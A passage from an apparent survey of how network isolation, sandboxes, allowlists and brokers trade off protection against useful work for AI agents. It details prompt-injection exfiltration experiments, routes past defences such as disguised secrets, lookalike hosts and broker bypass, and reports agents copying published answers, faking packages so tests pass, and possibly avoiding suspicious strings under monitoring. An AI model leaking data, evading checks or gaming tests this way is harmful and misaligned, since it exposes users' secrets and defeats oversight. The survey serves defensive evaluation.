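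The second version treated several ways of writing a line break as equivalent, then decoded the attached file and compared it with the approved text. In four new runs it delivered both benign messages and neither secret. In an earlier attempt with this version, one benign run had failed because the agent reached its turn limit before it tried to publish. The first version therefore blocked useful work because its format was badly specified, and the content could be checked without that loss.

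This success is narrow because the second version approves only one short public message, with or without one fixed attachment, and Singh and Srinivasa designed it after seeing why the first one failed. Real status reports differ each time, and a contract of this kind would reject any message not specified in advance. It suits messages with a few possible values, such as "passed" or "failed". For free text, an operator has to use looser checks, which will miss some secrets.

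### What a file sandbox costs

The restrictive sandbox in the main experiments limited both files and the network, so a separate measurement of file limits would be useful. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) comes close to providing one. Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a sensitive action should not also approve it. In Jing's system, one component drafts an action, fixed rules approve or refuse it, another component carries it out, and an auditor reviews the record.

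Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 prepared cases, which included legitimate operations, openly dangerous ones and disguised dangerous commands. The last two versions differ only in an operating-system sandbox. Jing says this sandbox limits where programs can write and delete, but does not say whether it cut network access. The results are evidence about file limits and cannot be counted as evidence for network isolation.

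Adding the sandbox reduced successful attacks from 36 to 9 of 117 disguised commands (30.8% to 7.7%). It also denied 6 of 54 legitimate operations, while the rules alone had denied none. Jing traces these denials to a configuration mismatch. The rules let the agent write to its workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the directory where the session started. An operator could probably recover much of that work by configuring both to allow writing in the same places.

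Singh and Srinivasa found that no local benign task failed in their sandbox, but it protected only one directory, which those tasks had no need to change. Jing's sandbox protected everything outside the workspace and denied about one legitimate operation in nine. If a team tightens file access when it cuts the network, some local tasks may fail because of the file restrictions rather than the loss of network access.

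Jing's headline figures come from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those (7.6%) took effect. This rate is close to the modelled 7.7%, but the five commands that took effect were not the five the model had predicted. One was a real escape that deleted a file on a different disk volume without warning.

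A direct comparison on the real system gives firmer support for the sandbox. Jing ran 88 commands with and without it. Of these, 45 were refused with the sandbox but executed without it, and none showed the reverse.

Jing also had three language models judge a sample of the cases and instructed them to require approval before anything dangerous. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, allowed 53 of 59 disguised commands and held back 1 of 30 legitimate ones. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission because an agent working alone might approve its own request. The models would have done better with an attentive person answering those requests.

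### Which process loses its network

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) did test a sandbox that cut off the network, and the results depended heavily on which programs were inside it. The title refers to a common flaw in agent security, in which a check approves the name of a file or command and the computer then acts on something else, as in the alias attack on SafeAgents. In Commey's system, the agent has no direct access to files, programs or the network. It sends each request to a trusted program called a broker, which works out exactly what the request would affect before deciding whether to carry it out. In this report's terms, this is a sandbox with no network route and strict host mediation.

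Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, 46 benign operations and 7 longer workflows against five configurations, without using a language model. The attack scripts simulate an agent that an attacker already fully controls, so every attack succeeds when there are no defenses. The attack counts show how many attacks each design can contain, but not how often an agent would follow injected instructions.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for human review | Benign operations completed | Workflows completed |
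|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 74/74 | 0 | 46/46 | 7/7 |
| List of allowed tools and hosts | 66/74 | 0 | 46/46 | 7/7 |
| The same list, with a command sandbox | 56/74 | 0 | 46/46 | 7/7 |
| Broker, with the agent process unconfined | 12/74 | 13 | 43/46 | 4/7 |
| Broker, with the agent process confined | 2/74 | 14 | 43/46 | 4/7 |

The command sandbox in the third row resembles those in current coding agents. Programs that the agent started had no network access, but the agent's own process was not confined and could still send requests. All the benign work succeeded, including the web requests. Most of the attacks also succeeded, so an operator could truthfully say that commands run without a network and still be badly exposed. The successful attacks included eight of the nine that Commey classed as network attacks and all eight that planted a file for the developer's own tools to run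 later.

The bottom two rows differ only in whether the agent process itself was confined. All ten attacks that tried to bypass the broker succeeded without confinement, because the agent could ignore the broker, and none succeeded with it. Confinement caused no benign operations or workflows to fail, because the broker was already handling all the legitimate requests. It restricted file access and the ability to start programs as well as network access, so the results for these ten attacks don't measure the effect of network isolation alone either.

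The three workflows that failed under the broker needed to start further programs, set up a separate Python environment, or use a form of git commit that the broker refuses. None failed for lack of a network connection, and the broker itself delivered the permitted web requests. In Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox without mediation, by contrast, every loss was a missing upload.

Two attacks still got through the complete system, both by sending a disguised secret to an approved destination. Commey's broker scans outgoing requests for common types of credentials, which catches a key copied exactly, but it missed both disguised secrets. Singh and Srinivasa's mediator, which was much less strict, had the same weakness.

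The 14 attacks held for review also complicate the comparison between harm and useful work. Commey did not count them as successes because no one approved the requests. In the tests of benign work, however, a simulated reviewer approved all 8 requests that arose across the 46 operations. The security figures therefore depend on a reviewer not approving harmful requests, while the utility figures depend on one approving every legitimate request. A tired reviewer who approved everything could let as many as 16 of the 74 attacks succeed, and one who refused everything would block some of the 43 operations counted as completed.

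## Attack experiments that compare allowlists with prompt-based defences

Many experiments on prompt injection record whether an attack succeeds but little or nothing about the agent's ordinary work, so they can't show how much network restrictions interfere with that work. They do test the obvious alternative of leaving the network open and instructing the model to ignore planted text. This prompt-based defence is easy to add and doesn't block any legitimate request, so if it worked well, there would be little reason to restrict the network.

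### A page summary that leaks a key

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, built an agent that automatically fetches any web address its user mentions and adds the page's text to the model's input. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model running locally. The model's input also included a secret API key. The user always asked for a summary of a page, which contained an instruction to "verify connectivity" by sending a web request with the key in the address.

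Lan and colleagues tested 16 versions of the attack 30 times each, for 480 runs. The instruction appeared in the page's title, metadata, body or link text, and it asked for the key whole or in four pieces. The page arrived directly or through redirects.

The attacker's server received at least one request in 423 attack runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the leak, so a user or filter that checked only that answer would have missed it.

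The agent contacted the attacker's server in 238 of 240 runs when the attack asked for the whole key at once, and in 185 of 240 when it asked for the key in pieces. How many of the split attacks disclosed anything is unclear. Lan and colleagues report sensitive data in the first request in 26.3% of those runs but within the first three requests in only 15.8%, which is impossible under their own definition. The combined rate of 88.1% therefore measures contact with the server, and the rate of disclosure may be lower.

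The set-up also favoured the attacker, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. The key was in plain view, the agent had minimal instructions, and the page text went in without any cleaning. Starting rates elsewhere vary enormously. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates its user's computer, and five products related to it. They report no network restrictions. Each product faced 15 exfiltration attempts:

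- None succeeded against KimiClaw, MaxClaw, or OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 mini.
- Two succeeded against ArkClaw and two against AutoClaw.
- Three succeeded against OpenClaw running Kimi-K2.5.
- Twelve succeeded against Tencent's QClaw.

Some of these attacks were counted as successful when the agent ran a command, with no evidence that data arrived anywhere. Even so, network isolation could prevent up to 12 of 15 leaks in one product, while in three other set-ups there was nothing for it to prevent.

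### Why the allowlist scored zero

Lan and colleagues compared defences by running one version of the attack 30 times under each. This version put the instruction in the page body, used direct delivery and sent the whole key in one request. The table shows the prompt-based defences and the two that check the address of each request.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted the request | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
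|---|---|---|
| None | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Hardened prompt | 20/30 | 20/30 |
| Markers around the page text | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Hardened prompt and markers | 17/30 | 17/30 |
| Domain allowlist | 30/30 | 0/30 |
| Rules about suspicious addresses | 25/30 | 0/30 |

The hardened prompt, an instruction to treat web content as data and follow only the user, cut the egress rate from 1.000 to 0.667. Markers that labelled the page as untrusted had no effect on their own. Adding them to the hardened prompt lowered the rate to 0.567, the best result for a prompt-based defence, but the further drop is only three runs and could easily be chance.

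With the allowlist in place, the attack still led the agent to attempt the request in all 30 runs, the same rate as with no defence, but the allowlist blocked every attempt. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model.

The zero in the last column is much weaker evidence, because it follows from the choice of the attacker's host. The allowlist contained three hosts from an imaginary company, plus example.com. Lan and colleagues put the attacker's server at evil-collector.net because it was clearly outside any reasonable list. A program that compares names exactly will block that host every time, so 3,000 runs would have revealed no more than 30 runs would.

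An attacker who knew the allowlist would look for a way out through one of its four hosts. Lan and colleagues mention compromised sites, hijacked subdomains and open redirects, which are pages on a trusted site that forward visitors to any address in the link. They didn't test any of these. The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* closes a related gap by rejecting connections whose encrypted set-up names a different host from the permitted one. A permitted host can still receive the secret, as happened in Singh and Srinivasa's experiments.

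The rules about suspicious addresses fit the attack even more closely, because they block any path containing "collect" and the attack sent its requests to /collect. Two filters that inspect the content of requests also scored zero, but those results are hard to interpret because the agent attempted the request in only 7 of 30 runs under one filter and in none under the other, even though the filters act only after the model has proposed a request. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious strings when monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it would detect the monitoring.

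The experiment also has no measure of useful work, because the summaries weren't scored. The attacker's page still reached the model under the allowlist, which suggests that the list covered only the agent's own requests and not the automatic fetching of pages. If it had covered both, the agent could have summarised pages from only four hosts.

### The same leak in different words

A prompt-based defence's score also depends on how the attacker phrases the request. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave a simple agent a secret token that it could send to only one trusted host, then had it read a hostile page and choose a single action. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials across ten kinds of plainly worded attack, but it leaked the token in all 20 trials where the page presented the token as a checksum to append to the summary.

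Rahman and Kim then rewrote the checksum page five ways, and the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording. An attacker who tried three of those wordings at random would succeed with at least one about 96% of the time.

The operator's wording mattered just as much. An ordinary confidentiality rule made little difference. With it, 31.9% of the reworded attacks succeeded, compared with 38.1% without it. None of 120 attacks succeeded under a longer rule that listed specific behaviours, such as signing, encoding and logging the token, and forbade sending it "in any form". When Rahman and Kim removed that phrase but kept the list, 39 of 80 attacks succeeded. So a prompt that stops every attack in a test can still depend on a few words that the operator has no reason to think are important.

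Their destination allowlist also scored zero, which they say is true by construction. Some pages directed the token to a host whose name began like the trusted one, and one such name deceived GPT-4o in 70% of trials. Unlike the prompts, the allowlist always blocks these hosts because it compares hostnames exactly. Rahman and Kim note that it would also block legitimate traffic to other hosts, but they did not measure how much.

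Attacks using the same kinds of page failed in all 48 trials against the ChatGPT product. Rahman and Kim could not tell which part of the product stopped the attacks, and they counted only leaks in the written reply. Still, the result is a reason not to apply attack rates from a bare model to a finished product.

### An allowlist of tools

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for an "allowlist", but it restricts tools, not network hosts. The "Net" in the title refers to the agent's job of helping staff run a computer network. The agent reads a ticket, alert or log and chooses one of six simulated tools. The static allowlist permits five of them and always blocks the sixth, which reconfigures network devices.

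Shayoni and colleagues ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small open-weight models, for 240 attacked cases. They also wrote ten scenarios in which a configuration change had genuine approval, for 30 cases across the models.

| Defence | Unsafe actions in attacked cases | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 30/30 |
| Safety instructions | 25.63% | 30/30 |
| Instructions repeated after the untrusted text | 21.67% | Not tested |
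| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.33% | Not tested |
| Second model call as judge | 10.00% | Not tested |
| Static allowlist | 5.00% | 0/30 |
| Check against approval records | 0.00% | 30/30 |

The allowlist blocked the proposed action in 186 attacked cases (77.50%). This rate measures how often the defence worked as intended, and is not a drawback. The undefended agent made an unsafe configuration change in the same number of cases.

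The allowlist also blocked legitimate work, stopping every approved change (last column). It made no difference in the 120 routine cases, such as diagnosing a slow connection, because none of them needed the blocked tool. Across routine and approved cases, the agent did something useful in 146 of 150 cases without the allowlist and 116 of 150 with it. The size of this 20-point loss reflects how many legitimate scenarios were designed to need that tool (10 of 50), just as the loss in Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox reflected their share of upload tasks.

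The remaining 5% of attacks were 12 cases in which the agent looked up the layout of the internal network through a tool that was still allowed. Blocking one tool thus affected only the harm and the work that depended on it, as the simple model predicts for network isolation. But the percentages can't be used to estimate how often an agent would leak data through allowlisted hosts, because they measure how often small models choose the wrong tool in a single step.

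The check against approval records is closer to strict host mediation. It allows a change only if the tool, device, configuration and time match a record that the attacker cannot edit. None of the attacks had a matching record, so the absence of successful attacks also follows from the design. In a separate test, the check allowed all 10 valid changes and blocked 90 with wrong or missing details.

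### Where instructions did as well

The results behind these averages differed widely between models, and the allowlist did not always stop the most attacks. With safety instructions alone, Qwen2.5-7B still took unsafe actions in 63.75% of attacked cases, but Llama 3.1-8B did so in only 3.75%, slightly below its 5.00% under the allowlist. The second model call also led to fewer unsafe actions than the allowlist on both Llama and Mistral-7B.

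Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) found another exception in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They ran 156 attacks against each defence on each of two small models. On Qwen2.5-7B, a security prompt cut the rate at which the model obeyed the attacker from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text and adding a model that detects injections cut it to 0%, while an external monitor that tied each action to the user's task let 7.7% of attacks through. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the monitor did better than the combination of marking and detection, at 1.3% against 12%.

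External rules also differ greatly in strength. Aljumaily and colleagues found that, of 33 working variations on their attacks, a plain list of permitted tools would let through 27, careful checks on the details of each call would let through 6, and the task-bound monitor would let through 1. A list of tools fails for much the same reason as a loose list of hosts, since the attacker can do harm with something the list permits.

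All these attacks were fixed in advance, which probably inflates the results of the prompt-based defences most. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier team attacked twelve published defences that work through the model or its input. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the team designed attacks for each one and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

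Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions outside the model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the team tested only one weak model with one hand-written attack template.

### Equal protection at unequal cost

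Two defences can stop nearly the same share of attacks but differ greatly in how many legitimate tasks they let the agent complete. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares the defences that come with AgentDojo, all on GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time with a classifier that screens for injections, and 6.5% with a tool filter, in which a model picks the tools a task needs before the agent starts. Benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, was 42.1% with the classifier and 69.7% with the filter, compared with 67.1% for the undefended agent.

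A defence's effect on utility can also vary between experiments. In *NOMOS* (2026), the same tool filter cut attack success from 46.5% to 11.8%, but benign utility fell by 20.8 points, to 58.3%, because the filter removed tools that the legitimate tasks needed. Repeating the user's request to the model barely reduced utility but still let 31.9% of attacks succeed. An operator who can tolerate some breaches might reasonably prefer repeating the request.

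## Capability benchmarks run under restricted networks

Capability benchmarks measure how much useful work an AI model can do. Several teams have recently run them with the network restricted, using harder and more varied tasks than those in the security experiments. None of these tests includes an attacker, so they measure how a restriction affects task completion but not how much protection it provides.

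### Twelve agents under three policies

The most detailed comparison uses Boundary-Bench, a tool that Davidovich and colleagues built to impose security policies on existing benchmarks. They applied it to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling old software or setting up a web server. They tested twelve models, each paired with a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and the other four in Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

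Under the open policy, the agent works as root, the Linux administrator account, with unrestricted network access. The non-root policy makes the agent an ordinary user but leaves the network open. The strictest policy also removes the remaining ways to gain privileges, makes most of the file system read-only, and sends all traffic through a proxy that permits 205 domains. Davidovich and colleagues adapted this list, which covers package registries, code hosts and large cloud providers, from the default in the web version of Claude Code. They added no domains for particular tasks.

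The agents received no warning about the restrictions. An agent that requested a page from an unlisted domain got an ordinary "forbidden" error and had to work out what to do next. Before each run, automatic probes checked that the restrictions were working.

### Tasks that no permitted solution can pass

An agent may fail under a strict policy because it did badly or because the policy made the task impossible. To tell these apart, Davidovich and colleagues looked for a solvability witness for each task, meaning a solution that passes the official test under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 tasks, and the team wrote new solutions for another 32 without changing the tasks. For example, one official solution installs a statistics package from the main archive for the R programming language, which is not on the policy's list of allowed sites. The replacement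 gets the same source code from a copy on GitHub and installs it in the agent's working directory.

The other seven tasks have no permitted solution. Six require the agent to put programs, packages, settings or logs in system directories that the policy makes read-only. Only the seventh is impossible because of the network. It asks for the number of tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and no listed host carries the file the agent needs. The test checks only the number, so an agent still passed this task in 13 runs by submitting the right one, perhaps from memory.

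Some of the official tests were also too narrow. Five accepted a program only if it was installed where an administrator would put it, so Davidovich and colleagues changed them to accept a copy in the agent's working directory as well. On one task, this raised the measured success rate under the strictest policy from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% under the open policy.

### What the policies cost

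The table gives results on all 89 tasks with the original tests. The last column compares the cost of running each agent under the strictest policy with its cost under the open one.

| Model | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Change in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
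| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |

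Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Success rates fell by between 7.1 points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5), while costs rose by between 16.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167.3% (Grok 4.5). The effect on Grok depended on its harness. When Davidovich and colleagues ran it in Codex instead, its success rate fell by 13.9 points and its cost rose by 98%.

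If a completed task is worth $50, as in the earlier worked example, the drop in completion rate costs more than the increase in running costs. Grok's running cost rose by about $0.87 per task, while its 7.1-point drop in completion rate costs $3.55 per task. Claude Sonnet 5's running cost rose by $0.27 per task, and its drop in completion rate costs $9.15. The extra running cost would matter more for long tasks that are expensive to run, or if a completed task were worth only a few dollars.

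The seven impossible tasks account for part of each loss. On the 82 tasks with a witness, the drop was between 2.4 and 13.5 points. The seven still matter to an operator whose work resembles them, because the policy prevents that work. The 82 tasks are a better measure of how well an agent copes with restrictions.

Among these 82 tasks, success fell mainly on the 32 whose official solution no longer worked. Average success on those tasks dropped from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the other 50 it dropped from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. This fits the security experiments, where restrictions barely affected work that did not depend on what they blocked. Operators can also predict how much a policy will reduce success by replaying known solutions under it before paying for any agent runs.

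Agents rarely gave up early. About 59% of the additional failures under the strictest policy were timeouts, and 37% were runs that finished with a wrong result. A longer time limit might turn some of these failures into successes, but the runs would cost more.

### Most of the loss came while the network was open

On the 82 tasks with a witness, average success was 72.5% under the open policy, 66.9% under the non-root policy and 65.1% under the strictest. The non-root policy, which doesn't restrict the network, therefore accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, or about three quarters. On all 89 tasks, the averages were about 74%, 61% and 59%, so the non-root policy accounted for an even larger share of the loss. This is probably because an ordinary user usually can't write to system directories, so most of the seven impossible tasks would have failed as soon as the agent lost root.

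The last 1.8-point drop doesn't measure the effect of the allowlist alone either, because that step also tightened file access and privileges. The drop also excludes any tasks that need both root and an unlisted host, since those already fail under the non-root policy. An agent that kept root but had to use the allowlist might therefore lose more than 1.8 points.

Chance variation is also large compared with a difference this small. Four agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) completed more tasks under the strictest policy than under the non-root one. The extra restrictions are unlikely to have helped them, so gaps of two or three points for a single agent probably mean little.

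In one task, the agent had to install an R package and use it to estimate some statistics. Under the strictest policy, the proxy refused the request to R's main archive in 31 of 36 runs. The agents then tried other sources until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository, and the estimates were correct in all but two runs. But limits on files and privileges kept the agents from installing the package for the whole system, so each put it in a private directory, where the official test couldn't find it. Those limits, rather than the allowlist, caused success to fall from 88.9% to zero.

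### What agents did when a connection failed

In Boundary-Bench, 36 official solutions need an outside host. They use 30 domains in total, only 9 of which are on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues had to replace 32 official solutions. The network rules were the only obstacle for 6 of these and one of several for 11. The other 15 failed because of limits on files or privileges.

The strictest policy blocked 5,800 actions, of which 5,250 (90.5%) were network connections. This share exaggerates the network's importance because agents kept retrying. Runs with a blocked connection averaged 10.5 each, and about 62% of blocked connections were repeat requests to a destination the proxy had already blocked, including some automatic retries by package installers. Counting runs gives a fairer comparison. Of the 2,051 runs with complete logs, 500 had a blocked connection, 283 a blocked use of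 privileges and 158 a blocked file change.

To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, under both the open and the strictest policy. One task was to build CompCert, a C compiler. Under the strictest policy, the success rate stayed at 84%, but the median cost of a run rose 2.9-fold. The other task was to set up Caffe, an older machine-learning program, and train it to classify images. Its success rate fell from 90% to 29% even though the median cost tripled.

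The researchers read all 200 transcripts from the restricted runs and attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building missing tools from source or looking for substitute data. The limits on files and privileges, as well as the network rules, had broken both official solutions, so these effects were not due to an allowlist alone.

### From 205 domains to none

Many tasks remained possible because the allowlist included substitute sources, and 23 of the 32 replacement solutions download something from a listed host. One downloads a language model's weights from Amazon's cloud storage because Hugging Face is not on the list, and another downloads a set of training images from GitHub. Without any network access, all 23 would fail unless someone had supplied the files in advance.

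A solvability witness is therefore valid only for the network policy under which it passed. Those 23 witnesses passed with access to 205 domains, so they don't show that the tasks can be solved with no network access. Davidovich and colleagues did not test a policy without a network, so their results can't be used to estimate how such a policy affects task completion.

Some of the 36 tasks whose official solutions use outside hosts might still be solvable under full isolation. Nine of the replacement solutions download nothing, and some official solutions fetch software that the task doesn't need. For example, one task is to summarise log files already on the machine. Its official solution first installs standard text tools, but the replacement doesn't.

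The allowlist is broad enough to supply substitutes, but it also gives an attacker places to receive stolen data, including github.com, Google's cloud storage and every address under amazonaws.com. A shorter list would give an attacker fewer such places but would also supply fewer substitutes.

Agents may stop trying to reach the network sooner when all access is blocked than when an allowlist permits some hosts. Under an allowlist, trying again is reasonable because one host may accept a connection after another refuses. *GameEngineBench* (2026) tested agents on programming tasks in the Unreal game engine without web access. The agents tried to reach the network in 140 runs, and all 274 attempts failed. That is about two attempts in each of those runs, far fewer than the 10.5 refusals in Boundary-Bench. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and counting methods differ.

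### When the open network supplies the answers

A benchmark can also overstate how much isolation reduces task completion. Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from public projects, so the solutions are already online. If an agent with network access copies them, isolation lowers its score without reducing the useful work it can do for an operator.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a benchmark of 731 programming tasks. In each task, the agent changes a real project's code, and hidden tests check the patch. They found that one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. The drop of 114 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, mostly reflects the loss of copied answers, so it is a poor measure of how blocking GitHub affects an agent's ability to program.

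Other teams found similar copying. In early runs for Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the published fix 71% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 programming tasks. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing software documentation, found that agents had retrieved the original change from the project's public record in 31% of runs on an earlier version. Both studies now let agents connect only to the model's provider.

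Restricting network access prevents honest research as well as copying. *DoGBench* acknowledges that internet access can be useful for this kind of work in ordinary use. A fair estimate of how isolation affects task completion would need a comparison condition in which agents can look things up online but can't find the answer itself. None of these benchmarks includes one.

The revised SWE-Bench Pro gives an upper bound on how much network isolation reduces task completion in software engineering. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed faulty tasks, which left 642. They also disabled web tools that run outside the sandbox and allowed the agent to connect only to the model. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, so an open network could have raised its score by at most 0.6 points. The weakest agent, which used Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%, and the resulting bound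 of 12.8 points is too loose to be much use.

These conditions are favourable for isolation because each task's container already holds the project and usually the packages it depends on. Few tasks need the network, and preloaded material covers most of those that do. The fixes were also public before the models were released, so some models may have memorised them.

The agent's own software sometimes needs preparation too. OpenCode, one of the harnesses that Liu and Han tested, downloads a search program the first time an agent uses it. The download fails offline, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. An operator who missed such a dependency might blame isolation for a failure that a few minutes of preparation would have prevented.

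Isolation can also produce false successes. In a few of Dan and colleagues' runs, an agent that couldn't download a package made a fake one that wasn't part of its patch, and the project then passed its tests in the agent's sandbox. These runs failed when the researchers applied the patch to a fresh copy of the project. Grading the work in the agent's sandbox would have underestimated how much useful work the restriction prevented.

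García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) came closer to full isolation in a test of security research, because they also ran the model on local hardware. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, they asked agents to write an input that would crash a program with a known flaw. The sandbox had no internet route and could reach only the model and a server that tested each input. Twelve versions of the open-weight Qwen models each solved between 12 and 21 of their 30 runs. Agents can therefore do some demanding work with no outside connection, but the study had no open-network comparison to measure how isolation affected performance.

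### Grading without a network

In the revised SWE-Bench Pro, the agent works without a network, but the tests that grade its patch still have one because 32 tasks download material at that stage. Isolating the whole process would require running those tests offline too. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, taking patches that had already passed the original SWE-Bench Pro and grading them again with networking disabled. Because the patches were already written, the study measures only whether good patches still pass when graded offline, not whether an agent could have written them offline.

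A network policy can make a task fail whatever the solution, so Ding and colleagues first checked each task with its reference solution, the fix that the project itself adopted. They counted a task as valid offline only if this solution passed all three runs and an empty patch failed all three. Of 120 tasks, 113 met this standard. Four of the other seven had incomplete results because their tests ran out of memory, and two failed even when the researchers supplied the missing packages. Going offline was clearly the cause in only one task, which was written in the programming language Go and had tests that needed packages the container didn't include.

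Every agent would score zero on that task offline, however good its patch, and the result would look like a drop in ability. The check with the reference solution serves the same purpose as a solvability witness, and it uses far fewer resources than running agents on a task that none of them can pass.

The researchers also re-graded archived results on SWE-bench Verified and found two more such tasks. The tests for these two tasks fetch a page from the internet, so grading offline changed the verdict on nine of the archived results.

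On the valid tasks, all 281 accepted patches that Ding and colleagues could evaluate still passed. Conditions were identical in both arms for 222 of these patches, so their results provide no evidence about the network's effect. Only the 59 Go patches, from 25 tasks, had extra packages available in one arm but not the other.

Zero rejections out of 59 can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that offline grading wrongly rejects just under 5% of good patches. If it wrongly rejected a share p of them, the chance of seeing no rejections in 59 independent cases would be (1 − p)^59, which falls to 5% when p is 4.95%. Ruling out a rate of 3% would take 99 independent patches with no rejections. Patches for the same task may also fail together, which would make the uncertainty larger.

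Ding and colleagues then tried 63 more Go tasks, but excluded four because the reference solution failed offline. Of the remaining 59, two had an accepted patch that failed one of its three offline runs. For one of those two, the reference solution crashed in the same way even with the packages supplied, so the cause may have been an unreliable test. They declared this part inconclusive under the rules they had set in advance.

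A smaller test examined preloading on 11 hand-picked tasks whose reference solutions change which packages the project uses. When the researchers disabled networking without preloading packages, the reference solutions failed on 8 of the 11 tasks. When they preloaded the packages that the reference solutions need, those solutions passed on all 11. With the same preloaded packages, 6 of 15 accepted patches by AI models failed because they used packages or versions that the reference solutions did not. All six passed once the researchers supplied those packages too.

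The value of preloaded material therefore depends on which solution the agent chooses. An engineer who stocks a container for the expected solution may block an equally good alternative. The figure of 6 in 15 probably overstates the problem for an agent that works offline from the start, because that agent would notice a missing package and could switch to one it had, whereas the patches in this test were already finished. Ding and colleagues also chose tasks that were likely to cause trouble, so the figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs.

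### A blocked shell with the web still open

Agents can often complete coding tasks without a network connection because most of the material is on the machine. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests work that depends on the live web, such as comparing products, planning trips and collecting current information, and checks the agent's claims against the web pages it cites. In a side experiment, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 25 of the 77 tasks under four settings.

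| Setting | Network access for shell commands | Other web access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's machine, search only | Blocked | Search tool | 77.4% |
| User's machine, computer use | Blocked | Browser | 78.4% |
| Container, 3,000-second limit | Full | None needed | 79.0% |
| Container, 900-second limit | Full | None needed | 73.5% |

The agent could reach the web in every setting. When the shell had no connection, the agent could still use a search tool or a browser, so the experiment compares different ways of reaching the web. The first two scores are within 1.6 points of the best one, but this isn't evidence that blocking the network entirely would have little effect on the scores. The settings also differed in where the agent ran, and a shorter time limit made a bigger difference than any change in access.

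Without web access, the agent would have had to supply current prices, dates and sources from memory, and it would probably have failed most of these tasks. In the simple model, nearly all of them need the network, and preloading can replace it for very few. The scores are some evidence that an agent doing this kind of work can lose its shell's connection with little effect on its performance if it keeps a search tool. With only 25 tasks, though, Huang and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of several points.

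The browser also allowed data to leave. In one computer-use run, the agent filled in a travel insurance form with the destination, the traveller's details and the cost of the trip. The user's task called for this, but an attacker could have planted an instruction to send data out the same way.

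## What deployed products do and what their makers report

The benchmark agents had nobody to ask for permission, but many deployed agents wait for a person's approval before running a command or contacting a new host. These requests take up the person's time and can leave the agent idle for hours. Isolation can remove many of them, and Anthropic reports the clearest figures on how many.

### Fewer permission prompts

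At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of the requests, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Most commands from a coding agent are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmful requests that users approved, which would be better evidence.

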